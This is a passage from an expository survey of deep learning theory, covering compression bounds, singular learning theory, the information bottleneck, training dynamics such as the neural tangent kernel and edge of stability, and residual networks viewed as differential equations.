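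A test set gives a better guarantee than the theoretical bounds do. The 4.2-million-parameter network misclassified 0.82 per cent of 10,000 held-out images, so by Hoeffding's inequality its true error rate is below about 2 per cent, with the same 95 per cent confidence. The theoretical bounds are therefore useful only if they show why the error is low.

Lotfi and colleagues offer evidence that their guarantee moves in the same direction as real performance. Both get worse when the researchers shuffle the pixels of all images in the same way, which destroys the visual structure. Both improve when the network has first learned from another data set and, for rotated digits, when the architecture treats rotated inputs consistently.

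Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the parts of the bound and argued that it mainly measures how well the compression works and does little to explain why the original network generalises. The compressed network makes many mistakes on its own training data, and this error rises towards the test error as the training set grows. Meanwhile, the complexity term hardly changes with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10.

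Zhang and Louis found other measures even less reliable. Changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) moved the path norm, a popular measure of weight size, from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the test error barely changed. They had more success with a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. It ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error as data increased. But they computed it with an approximation for very wide networks, which leaves out feature learning and any effect of the optimiser.

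### Is there still a mystery?

Wilson, who also co-wrote the work on compression bounds, argues that fitting noise and still generalising is neither mysterious nor special to deep learning. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on each coefficient that doubles with every power of x. If the data follow a smooth curve, the low powers can fit it with little penalty, and the coefficients of the high powers stay close to zero. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the high powers and fits every point. It can represent almost anything, but the penalty favours simple curves. Wilson calls this combination a soft inductive bias.

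Wilson explains double descent in the same way. As a network gets larger, its test error can fall, then rise around the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then fall again. Beyond that size, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Flat solutions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, make up a growing share of these as the network grows, and they are easier to compress. Gradient descent has its own biases, but Wilson thinks good generalisation does not depend on them, since drawing weights at random until the training loss is low can also give competitive networks. He considers several things poorly understood, including why larger networks are more strongly biased towards compressible solutions and how networks learn useful representations.

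Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this reasoning changes what "simple" refers to. In the classical theory, a small class of functions gives a generalisation guarantee however complicated its members are. The newer accounts call an individual function simple, but its simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The functions sin(αx), for example, have only one parameter, yet their VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds apply to individual networks, but point out that the bounds are tight only if functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code. That is an assumption about the world or the data, and they think the name "Occam's razor" makes it look like an established principle.

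Wilson answers the worry about language with the invariance theorem. Changing from one programming language to another lengthens the shortest description of any function by at most the length of a program that translates between them. He puts this at kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. But for the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10, one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, would on its own add 24 percentage points to the Occam bound.

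The bound holds for every prior fixed in advance, so it does not depend on the assumption. If a network fits its data and has a short description, the theorem explains why it generalises, but not why short descriptions exist for tasks such as recognising cats. Wilson answers that real-world data and neural networks are both biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the general claim that the world is simple too strong to explain much. They outline two alternatives without endorsing either. The way people collect and label data sets may put simple patterns into them, or researchers may have to justify the assumption separately for each kind of task.

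### Singular learning theory

Counting parameters is also misleading for a geometrical reason, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe explained with singular learning theory. The theory covers models in which some changes to the parameters have no effect. Suppose a hidden ReLU neuron has one input weight w₁ and one output weight w₂, and the loss is lowest when the neuron contributes nothing. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value. If the inputs are symmetric around zero, the neuron adds squared error proportional to w₁²w₂². In a regular model, every parameter matters, and the extra loss near the optimum looks like w₁² + w₂².

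The two cases differ in how much room there is for good solutions. Let both weights range from −1 to 1, and take the share of this square in which the extra loss is below ε:

regular: πε/4; singular: √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

For ε = 0.0001, these shares are 0.008 per cent and 5.6 per cent. The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε in such a formula, so it is 1 in the regular example and 1/2 in the singular one. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, but a singular model's λ can be much smaller.

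The coefficient matters because of a quantity that Bayesian statisticians call the free energy. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the training data, averaged over all possible weights. For large n it is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss. The second term comes from the volumes above. Weights whose extra loss is below about 1/n describe n examples almost as well as the best weights do, they fill a share of the space of roughly n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this share is λ log n. For n = 50,000, this costs 10.8 in the regular example and 5.4 in the singular one, apart from smaller terms. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects this with description length, since a model with a small λ can be much more compressible than its number of parameters suggests.

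The formula also describes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region of weights has an average loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ 10 lower. The simpler region has the lower free energy until n reaches about 9,100, after which the more accurate region does and a Bayesian learner would switch to it. Such a learner's expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. If the small Inception network were a regular model, λ would be about 825,000 and λ/n about 16, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3.

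Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical trained network, so researchers estimate it around the particular weights w\* that training has reached. The method of *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) takes small, noisy gradient steps from w\*, with a pull that keeps the weights nearby, and records the average loss along the way. The estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w\*).

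In an ordinary bowl-shaped valley, each direction contributes 1/2 to this estimate. A direction in which the weights can move freely contributes nothing.

One criticism is that the theorems describe Bayesian learning with very large n, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent and often have more parameters than examples. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that Bayesian learning is the best understood case for singular models. Supporters can reply that the local coefficient still measures the geometry around a trained solution, however training reached it. That is reasonable, but the link between λ and a real network's test error then has to be established by experiment.

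Another concern is that the estimate depends on the step size, the noise and the strength of the pull. Researchers can check estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions, because the exact coefficients are known. Estimates have matched the theory for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. This check is rarely possible for networks with nonlinear activations.

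An objection like that of Sterkenburg and colleagues applies here. The theory shows that solutions with a small λ have an advantage, but not why good solutions for photographs should have a small λ. Its defenders can reply that λ depends on the data as well as the architecture and so measures how well the two match, but this does not explain why they match.

### The information bottleneck

Simplicity can also be defined by what each layer keeps of its input. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed describing a layer by its mutual information with the input and with the label. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. In their account, a good layer would keep the input's information about the label and discard the rest.

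Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby then reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that small networks train in two phases. In the first, the layers gain information about the label. In the second, which is much longer, they lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of gradient steps and thought it explained why the networks generalise well.

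Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged this in 2018. The original networks used tanh neurons, and the measurement sorted each neuron's output into bins. As the weights grow during training, most tanh outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins, so the measured information about the input drops. Saxe and colleagues generally saw no compression phase with ReLU neurons, whose outputs have no upper limit. They also found networks that generalised without compressing, and tanh networks that compressed even when training had no randomness.

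If a network is deterministic and its inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is typically infinite, so the reported number depends on the width of the bins used to estimate it. Bernhard Geiger's review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) concludes that the observed compression is often geometric, meaning that inputs move closer together in the hidden layers without any real loss of information. The general aim of keeping what matters for the label still guides the design of training methods, but the claim that all networks go through a compression phase, and generalise because of it, has not held up.

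### Bounds and single decisions

These bounds all concern average error over new inputs, so they do not answer the patient's question about one particular scan. Two networks that each err on at most 8.78 per cent of scans could disagree on as many as 17.56 per cent of them. The Occam bound uses only two facts about a network, its training error and its description length, so it cannot show which of the two networks classified a scan for the better reason.

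A tight bound can also hold for a network that decides for a bad reason. The rule that snow means "wolf" is short, so if it fits the training photographs, the Occam bound correctly guarantees a low error on new photographs from the same source, but not on photographs of wolves on grass.

The short description behind a compression bound does not help the patient either. In the method of Lotfi and colleagues, it is a list of rounded coordinates along random directions in weight space. The patient could count the list's bits but could not learn from it which part of the scan mattered or what change would have reversed the answer. The proofs by Gross and colleagues come closer to providing this information because they start from an account of what the network computes.

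## The view that training dynamics hold the explanation

A compression bound shows why a network with a short description generalises, but not how gradient descent selects such a network from the many that fit the training data. Simon and colleagues, who proposed learning mechanics in April 2026, look for the answer in the training process. In their comparison with physics, the weights are a position, the gradients act as forces, and training settles near a minimum of the loss. They aim to predict accurately the aggregate measurements of typical networks, such as the loss at each stage of training, whereas the bounds of statistical learning theory must hold in the worst case.

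The case for this view rests partly on simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, and partly on regularities that experimenters measured in real networks before anyone could explain them.

### The deep linear network

A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it can only compute linear functions and is poorly suited to tasks such as image recognition. Its training dynamics are still nonlinear, because its output depends on the product of the layers' weights.

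*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training dynamics of a linear network with two weight matrices, y = W₂W₁x, trained with squared error and very small steps. It assumes whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable. The training data then affect learning only through the input-output correlations, which a standard matrix decomposition splits into separate modes. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and has a strength s. In data about living things, a strong mode might link the features that separate animals from plants, and a weak one the features that separate two kinds of finch.

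For suitable starting weights the modes do not interact. Let a be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to its output pattern. Gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab, which is the strength that the network has learned so far, obeys

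τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor s − u is the remaining error. The factor u makes learning slow at first, because a weight in one layer receives almost no gradient while its partner in the other layer is close to zero. From a starting value u₀ the solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

A mode of strength s is half learned at time (τ/2s)·log(s/u₀ − 1). Apart from the logarithm, this time is inversely proportional to s. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.000001, two modes of strength 4 and 1 develop as follows.

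| Time | Share of the strength-4 mode learned | Share of the strength-1 mode learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 1.9 | 50% | 0.004% |
| 3.0 | 99.98% | 0.04% |
| 6.9 | 100% | 50% |
| 9.0 | 100% | 98.5% |

The strong mode reaches its halfway point 3.6 times sooner. The ratio is slightly less than four because the strong mode has further to grow from the same starting value.

This ordering comes from depth. A single linear layer trained on the same data follows u(t) = s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so every mode is half learned at time 0.69, whatever its strength. If training stopped at time 3, the two-layer network would have learned the strong mode and practically nothing of the weak one. Some theorists think this helps generalisation, because real structure tends to produce strong modes and noise tends to produce weak ones.

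Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns, whose 1,000 output features came from a branching tree of categories. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, even though their modes interacted. Networks with tanh neurons did too, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

The same equations keep the difference a² − b² constant during training, because multiplying a by any number and dividing b by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Noether's theorem makes a similar link between symmetries and conserved quantities in physics. In ReLU networks, doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights also leaves the function unchanged. Simon and colleagues therefore count conservation laws among the results that carry over from linear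 to nonlinear networks, although these laws hold exactly only for infinitely small training steps.

### Implicit bias

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one the network ends up with. Theorists call the method's tendency to favour certain settings implicit bias, because it doesn't come from a penalty in the loss.

A model with two weights shows the effect. If the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Every gradient points along (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero ends at the weights (1, 2), which have the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. In a second model, each weight is a product of two equal factors, as in a deep linear network, and each product starts at one millionth. The weight on the larger input grows faster, and its growth speeds up as it gets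 larger, so training ends near (0.002, 2.5). Both models fit the training example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts almost 0.

Which answer is better depends on the data. The second model will generalise well if only a few inputs matter, and badly if many matter a little. Small starting weights, greater depth, noisier gradient steps and weight decay strengthen this kind of preference for few modes. For classification, theorists have also proved that certain networks, including ReLU networks without biases, tend towards solutions with a large margin, meaning that the correct class's score exceeds the others by as much as possible relative to the size of the weights.

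Simon and colleagues concede that such results exist only for specific settings, and they list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise any general measure of complexity. The competitive results from randomly drawn weights, which Wilson cites, are also evidence against gradient descent being the only explanation. The architecture may therefore produce much of the preference for simple functions, with the training method adding to it.

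### The neural tangent kernel

Deep linear networks are linear in the input and nonlinear in the weights. Theorists can also make the opposite simplification and keep the nonlinear dependence on the input while approximating the network as linear in its weights. Around the starting weights θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights along a combination of these gradients, one for each training example. Substituting that movement into the approximation gives the rate at which the output for any input x changes:

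df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

The function K, the neural tangent kernel, is large for two inputs whose outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Correcting an error on one training image therefore also shifts the output for every other image, in proportion to the value of K for the two images.

Because K stays fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. The kernel's values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix, and an error pattern that is an eigenvector of this matrix shrinks as exp(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is zero, the training error goes to zero, even though the original network's loss is not convex. Patterns with large eigenvalues shrink fastest, and for common architectures these are typically the smoother ones. At the end of training, the output for a new input x is its initial value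 plus a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ.

Theorists have used this solution to predict the average test error of linearised networks from the kernel and the data, and the predictions match experiments well. Linearised networks also reproduce double descent. The remaining question is whether real networks behave like linearised ones.

### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, the hidden representations barely change during training and the linear approximation stays accurate, whereas in the rich regime the representations adapt to the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that the scale of the output can determine which regime occurs.

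Suppose a network has two weights and its output for some fixed input is α(w₁w₂ − 1). Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0. If the label is 1, training has to raise w₁w₂ to 1 + 1/α. For α = 1, the product doubles and so does the tangent kernel, so the linear approximation fails. For α = 100, both rise by only 1 per cent. A large multiplier lets tiny changes in the weights produce the required change in output, so the features barely have to change. Chizat and colleagues proved more generally that, if the output starts at zero and the training time is fixed, the difference between the network's output and that of its linear approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

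They then tested whether good image classifiers are lazy. They trained VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with α set to powers of ten from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy dropped markedly as α grew, then levelled off. They also trained much wider networks, setting α to 10 million for the linearised versions, and confirmed that almost every ReLU neuron was active on the same inputs before and after training.

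| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Linear method on random features | not given | 84.2% |

Lazy training lowers accuracy somewhat less than these figures suggest. The linearised networks did not fit their training data, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned kernel. Many of its eigenvalues are so small that training would take far too long. Other researchers used an architecture designed to avoid this problem, and their linearised network reached 77.4 per cent. That is still well below the standard networks, and below a linear method that learns no features. Much of the accuracy of good image classifiers evidently comes from features that change during training.

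Width can change the effective scale. With the usual random starting weights, whose size shrinks as one over the square root of the width, an infinitely wide network is lazy because so many neurons contribute to the output that each has to change only negligibly. If the last layer's weights shrink faster, as one over the width, the hidden neurons have to change more to compensate, and even an infinitely wide network learns features.

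So the neural tangent kernel gives a complete theory of a regime in which the best image classifiers do not operate. Zhao (2026) likewise argues in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how they learn features. The theory of the lazy regime still has uses, however, because some recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to that regime during fine-tuning, when developers briefly train an existing model on a new task.

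### The edge of stability

No exact solution exists for training realistic networks in the rich regime, but some aggregate quantities follow simple rules. One is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction.

In textbook theory, gradient descent with learning rate η converges only if the sharpness S is below 2/η. On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With S = 20 and η = 0.09, this factor is −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x moves further away at every step.

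Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks while training them with the whole training set at every step. In one experiment, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, for which the stability threshold is a sharpness of 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite short-term fluctuations.

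Several checks support the view that the learning rate determines where the sharpness stops rising. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the rate midway through training so that the border moved from 200 to 300, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new border. They also tested momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. For a common variant of momentum, the border is (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness settled there.

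Avoiding the edge of stability is impractical. When a VGG network was trained with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so keeping training stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009.

The rule is exact only when each step uses all the training data. When each step uses a small random batch, as is usual in practice, the sharpness does not settle at a particular value, although the learning rate and batch size still influence it strongly. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training. Nobody has explained why it initially rises in realistic networks, and the 2021 paper does not claim that it is related to generalisation.

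### Training as curvature-penalised flow

Why does training not diverge at the edge? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, published at a conference in 2025, answer this by keeping one more term than usual in the expansion of the gradient. Suppose the weights swing around an average position w along the sharpest direction q, and are currently a distance x away from it. The gradient there is approximately

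∇L(w) + xS(w)q + ½x²∇S(w),

where L is the loss and S the sharpness. The middle term pushes the weights back and forth and averages out to zero. The last term contains x², which is never negative, so it does not average out. It pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and more strongly the larger the swings are. Instability therefore corrects itself. Averaged over the swings, the weights follow

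dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average of x². This is gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature. Cohen and colleagues call the path a central flow, and choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η.

That choice builds the observed edge into the theory, so only the equation's other predictions can support it. On six architectures, including image networks and transformers, the central flow stayed close to the real path of the weights and correctly predicted the size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. The loss never rises along the flow, so the spikes in the real loss come from the swings around it.

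The account also separates two effects of a higher learning rate, which speeds up training and confines the weights to regions where the loss is less sharply curved. Simon and colleagues conclude that, for training on all the data at once, the learning rate now has a mathematical explanation.

This account has substantial limits. The derivation is not a proof, and the experiments used small networks because calculating the flow takes a lot of computation. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, often fails for networks with ReLU neurons, and tends to be less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. It does not yet cover training on small random batches. Because the equation treats the loss as a black box, it gives the strength of the curvature penalty but not how the penalty affects what the network learns.

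### What the first layer comes to measure

A different law concerns the features themselves. Let W₁ be the weight matrix of the first layer. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ records which combinations of input coordinates that layer amplifies. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that after training this matrix is proportional to the average gradient outer product,

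W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average over training inputs of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x) is now the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The right-hand side records which changes of input affect the output most. In short, the first layer amplifies an input direction to the degree that the network's answer depends on it. Similar relations hold for later layers.

The hand-built network for the two Gaussian clouds satisfies the law. Its output 2x₁ has gradient (2, 0) everywhere, so the only non-zero entry on the right-hand side is 4, for the horizontal coordinate. Its neurons have input weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the only non-zero entry of W₁ᵀW₁ is 2, in the same place. If we add the idle neuron max(0, x₂), W₁ᵀW₁ gains a non-zero entry for the vertical coordinate while the gradients stay the same, and the law fails. The law is therefore a claim about what training produces, since not every network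 that computes the same function satisfies it.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the two sides of the law was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero in these experiments, which reduces the effect of random starting weights on the result and so makes a high correlation more likely. In networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97.

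The gradient matrix also showed that one network relied on the eyes to detect lipstick, which it did with 90.79 per cent accuracy. Giving every test photograph the same person's lips lowered the accuracy by only 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22 per cent. Anyone can compute these gradients for any differentiable classifier without knowing the law, but the law adds that such shortcuts arise because training strengthens whatever already moves the output most, whether or not people consider it relevant.

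*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) puts the law on firmer ground and also limits it. Training with weight decay stops when the pull of the loss on the weights balances the pull of the penalty. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, multiplying this balance by W₁ᵀ gives

λW₁ᵀW₁ = −average over training examples of gᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to its input xᵢ. This relation must hold at the end of such training. The paper derives from it why the gradient outer product law usually holds, and proves that in some settings the law's predictions are nearly uncorrelated with the real weights. The law is thus a good approximation with known exceptions. Neural collapse, a regularity in the last hidden layer, has a comparable status as an observation that theorists later derived under stated conditions.

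### Choosing a learning rate for a large network

The clearest practical success of this research concerns network width. Developers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which is too expensive for the largest networks. With the usual settings, the best rate changes with network size, so testing rates on a small network does not help.

The last layer's output is a sum over n hidden neurons, Σ aⱼhⱼ. One gradient step with learning rate η changes each aⱼ by an amount proportional to ηhⱼ, so it changes the output by an amount proportional to η Σ hⱼ², which grows like ηn. The learning rate for this layer therefore has to fall as 1/n to keep this change constant as the network widens.

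Greg Yang and colleagues carried out this analysis for every layer. They wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width, and asked which powers keep training both stable and effective as the width goes to infinity. Every acceptable choice is either lazy or rich. The rich choice is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in which the features of every layer keep changing at a steady rate however wide the network is. Once the powers are set, the constants can be found using a small network.

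Simon and colleagues reproduced the test on transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard settings, but stayed nearly constant with μP. Developers can therefore tune a narrow network and use the same learning rate for a wide one. This behaviour was predicted in advance for a rich, nonlinear network, and neither of the exactly solvable models provides such a prediction.

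The theory still does not fully explain why the method works, because it concerns infinite width, and the method already works at widths where the limit could be a poor approximation. There is some evidence that a few summary statistics of the weights settle quickly as width increases and largely determine the best learning rate.

### Objections and replies

Sceptics point out that able people have sought a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that established sciences also took decades to form. This removes one reason for pessimism, but it does not show that a general theory exists. Scaling laws, for example, are among the most dependable regularities in the field, yet no theory can reliably predict their exponents for realistic networks. Zhao warns more generally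 that such a law can summarise behaviour without explaining what produces it.

Critics also object that the solved models are far simpler than a large language model. Defenders reply that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and learning-rate transfer supports this. But no one yet has a general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its inputs and its weights, as real networks are, and the existing ones each cover a special case.

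The lack of a theory of data is a more serious gap. The equations for the deep linear network take the strengths of the modes as given by the data. The neural tangent kernel predicts good generalisation only if the right answers line up with the patterns that the kernel learns quickly. Neither theory explains why photographs of cats should have the structure that it relies on. Simon and colleagues agree that the field needs a theory of data alongside a theory of training, and mention shared statistical regularities of images, sound and text as a starting point. Until such a theory exists, learning mechanics faces the same difficulty that Sterkenburg and colleagues raised about simplicity. It can explain how a network exploits structure in the world, but has to assume that the structure is there.

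Much of the programme also depends on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Width is the best studied case, and theorists are also exploring infinite depth. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, but in its present form it implies that finite size saves computation but typically makes a network worse. Refuting it would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

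Chizat and colleagues found that ordinary finite networks do far better than lazy ones, which appears to count against the hypothesis. Defenders can answer that the right infinite limit is the rich one, which preserves feature learning. High learning rates and small batches are harder to explain, because both depart from the infinite ideal and both sometimes improve generalisation. The central flow suggests a defence, since a smooth path with a curvature penalty can reproduce the effect of large steps. But if defenders may add a new penalty whenever finiteness turns out to help, almost nothing could count against the hypothesis. A fairer test would fix the infinite system beforehand and check whether real networks approach its performance from below as they grow.

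### Average laws and single decisions

Learning mechanics mainly addresses one of the three questions about deep networks: why the expected error is low. It predicts that error numerically for lazy networks and partly explains which solutions training tends to reach in rich ones. It also helps explain how the layers transform their inputs, but only through aggregate quantities such as W₁ᵀW₁.

The training-dynamics view is not meant to explain why a network flagged a particular patient's scan. In the lazy regime it comes close, however, because the network's output is its value before training plus a weighted sum of the new scan's similarities to the training scans. Researchers have used this formula to build methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. A patient could learn from these methods which earlier scans most influenced the result, but not which part of the image made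 them count as similar. In a rich network, the kernel that measures similarity changes as the features develop, so the sum over the starting kernel no longer gives the network's output.

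## The view that layers act as steps in time

Training happens in steps, and so does the passage of a single input through the trained layers. In the second process, depth acts as time. The input is the state at time 0, the first layer's representation is the state at time 1, and the final state determines the label. Mathematicians can then ask the questions physicists ask about the weather or a stirred liquid, such as how far apart two nearly identical starting points end up. This approach mainly addresses how the layers transform their inputs, which is one of the three questions about deep networks.

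### Residual networks and differential equations

The comparison works best for residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the representation instead of replacing it:

h(k+1) = h(k) + f_k(h(k)).

Euler's method for solving differential equations has the same form. To follow dh/ds = h from h = 1 at s = 0 to s = 1, it repeatedly adds a small multiple of the current value. Ten steps give 2.594, a hundred give 2.705, and the exact answer is about 2.718. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is the limit of a ResNet with infinitely many layers, each making an infinitely small correction. Its weights are functions of a continuous depth s.

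A trained ResNet need not approximate a neural ODE, because training could make neighbouring layers do quite different things. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, proved that this does not happen under certain conditions. They multiplied each layer's correction by 1/L, where L is the depth, used a smooth activation function and gave every layer the same random starting weights. For any fixed training time, the difference between neighbouring layers' weights then stays below a constant divided by L, so a very deep network still approximates a neural ODE after training.

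Their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs suggest that this property has a drawback. The researchers judged smoothness by eye from plots of individual weights. GELU, in the table, is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

| Activation function | Starting weights | Test accuracy | Trained weights vary smoothly with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in every layer | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent in each layer | 85.7% | No |
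| ReLU | Same in every layer | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent in each layer | 88.4% | No |

The only network in the table that approximates a neural ODE in this sense is also the least accurate. But the test may be too strict, since individual weights can jump from layer to layer while the average effect of many neurons changes smoothly. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) proves that ResNets with independent random starting weights also approach a differential equation, in which the correction at each depth is an average over neurons. The error has several parts, including one proportional to 1/L and another proportional to √(D/(LM)), where D is the length of the representation and M is the number of neurons per layer block. Quadrupling the depth L halves the latter. The theorem covers a fixed number of training steps and simpler blocks than those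 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

### Two limits of infinite depth

The two common multipliers are 1/L and 1/√L. Suppose that each of 10,000 layers adds a number of size 1. If all the numbers have the same sign, they add up to 10,000, but if the signs are random, the total is typically about 100. Multiplying by 1/L turns these totals into 1 and 0.01, so the random part disappears as depth grows and a smooth path remains. Multiplying by 1/√L turns them into 100 and 1, so the random part remains. Any part that has the same sign across layers must then be weak, or the total would grow without limit as depth increases.

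*Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) shows that with the multiplier 1/√L and independent random weights, an input's path before training approaches a jagged solution of a stochastic differential equation as depth grows. Cont, Rossier and Xu found in *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) that the limit for trained weights may be an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one or neither, depending on how the weights scale with depth.

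Researchers disagree about whether to multiply each layer's output by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Training has to move the final representation by a moderate amount, so each layer should contribute about 1/L of that movement. This lets a layer's output, before multiplication, change by an amount of order one under 1/L, but only by about 1/√L under 1/√L, which is 0.01 for 10,000 layers. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports the objection that such a small change makes a layer with more than one weight matrix effectively linear in its weights, a lazy regime within each layer. Supporters of 1/√L argue that it keeps the layers different from one another, a property called feature diversity that 1/L may lack.

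Both choices appear to lead to well-behaved limits. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) trained ResNets with the multiplier 1/√L and one weight matrix per layer on CIFAR-10, and found that their distance from the infinite limit shrank in proportion to 1/depth plus 1/width. So depth can act as time in two ways, and a ResNet does not have to follow a smooth path.

### Measuring how much the layers stretch

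Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can start very close together. If their paths through the layers are smooth, the layers can separate them only by stretching the space between them. Lyapunov exponents, which physicists use to detect chaos, measure this stretching and apply to any differentiable network, residual or not.

Let J_k(x) be the Jacobian of layer k's representation with respect to the input x. By the chain rule, it is the product of the Jacobians of the first k layers. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the largest factor by which those layers stretch any tiny step away from x. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

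λ_k(x) = (1/k) log σ₁(J_k(x)).

If three layers stretch a small difference from length 0.001 to 0.008, and stretch no other difference by a larger factor, the exponent is (1/3) log 8 = 0.69, so the difference doubles at each layer on average. A negative exponent means that all small differences shrink. The exponent has to come from the whole product rather than from each layer separately. For example, if one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each layer stretches some differences by a factor of two, but together they leave every difference unchanged, so the exponent is zero.

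The exponent also affects whether a deep network can be trained. Over 100 layers, an exponent of 0.1 multiplies a difference by about 22,000, and an exponent of −0.1 divides it by the same amount. Backpropagation multiplies by the same matrices in reverse order, so gradients explode or vanish too. Developers therefore choose the size of the random starting weights so that the exponent begins near zero.

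### Ridges in trained networks

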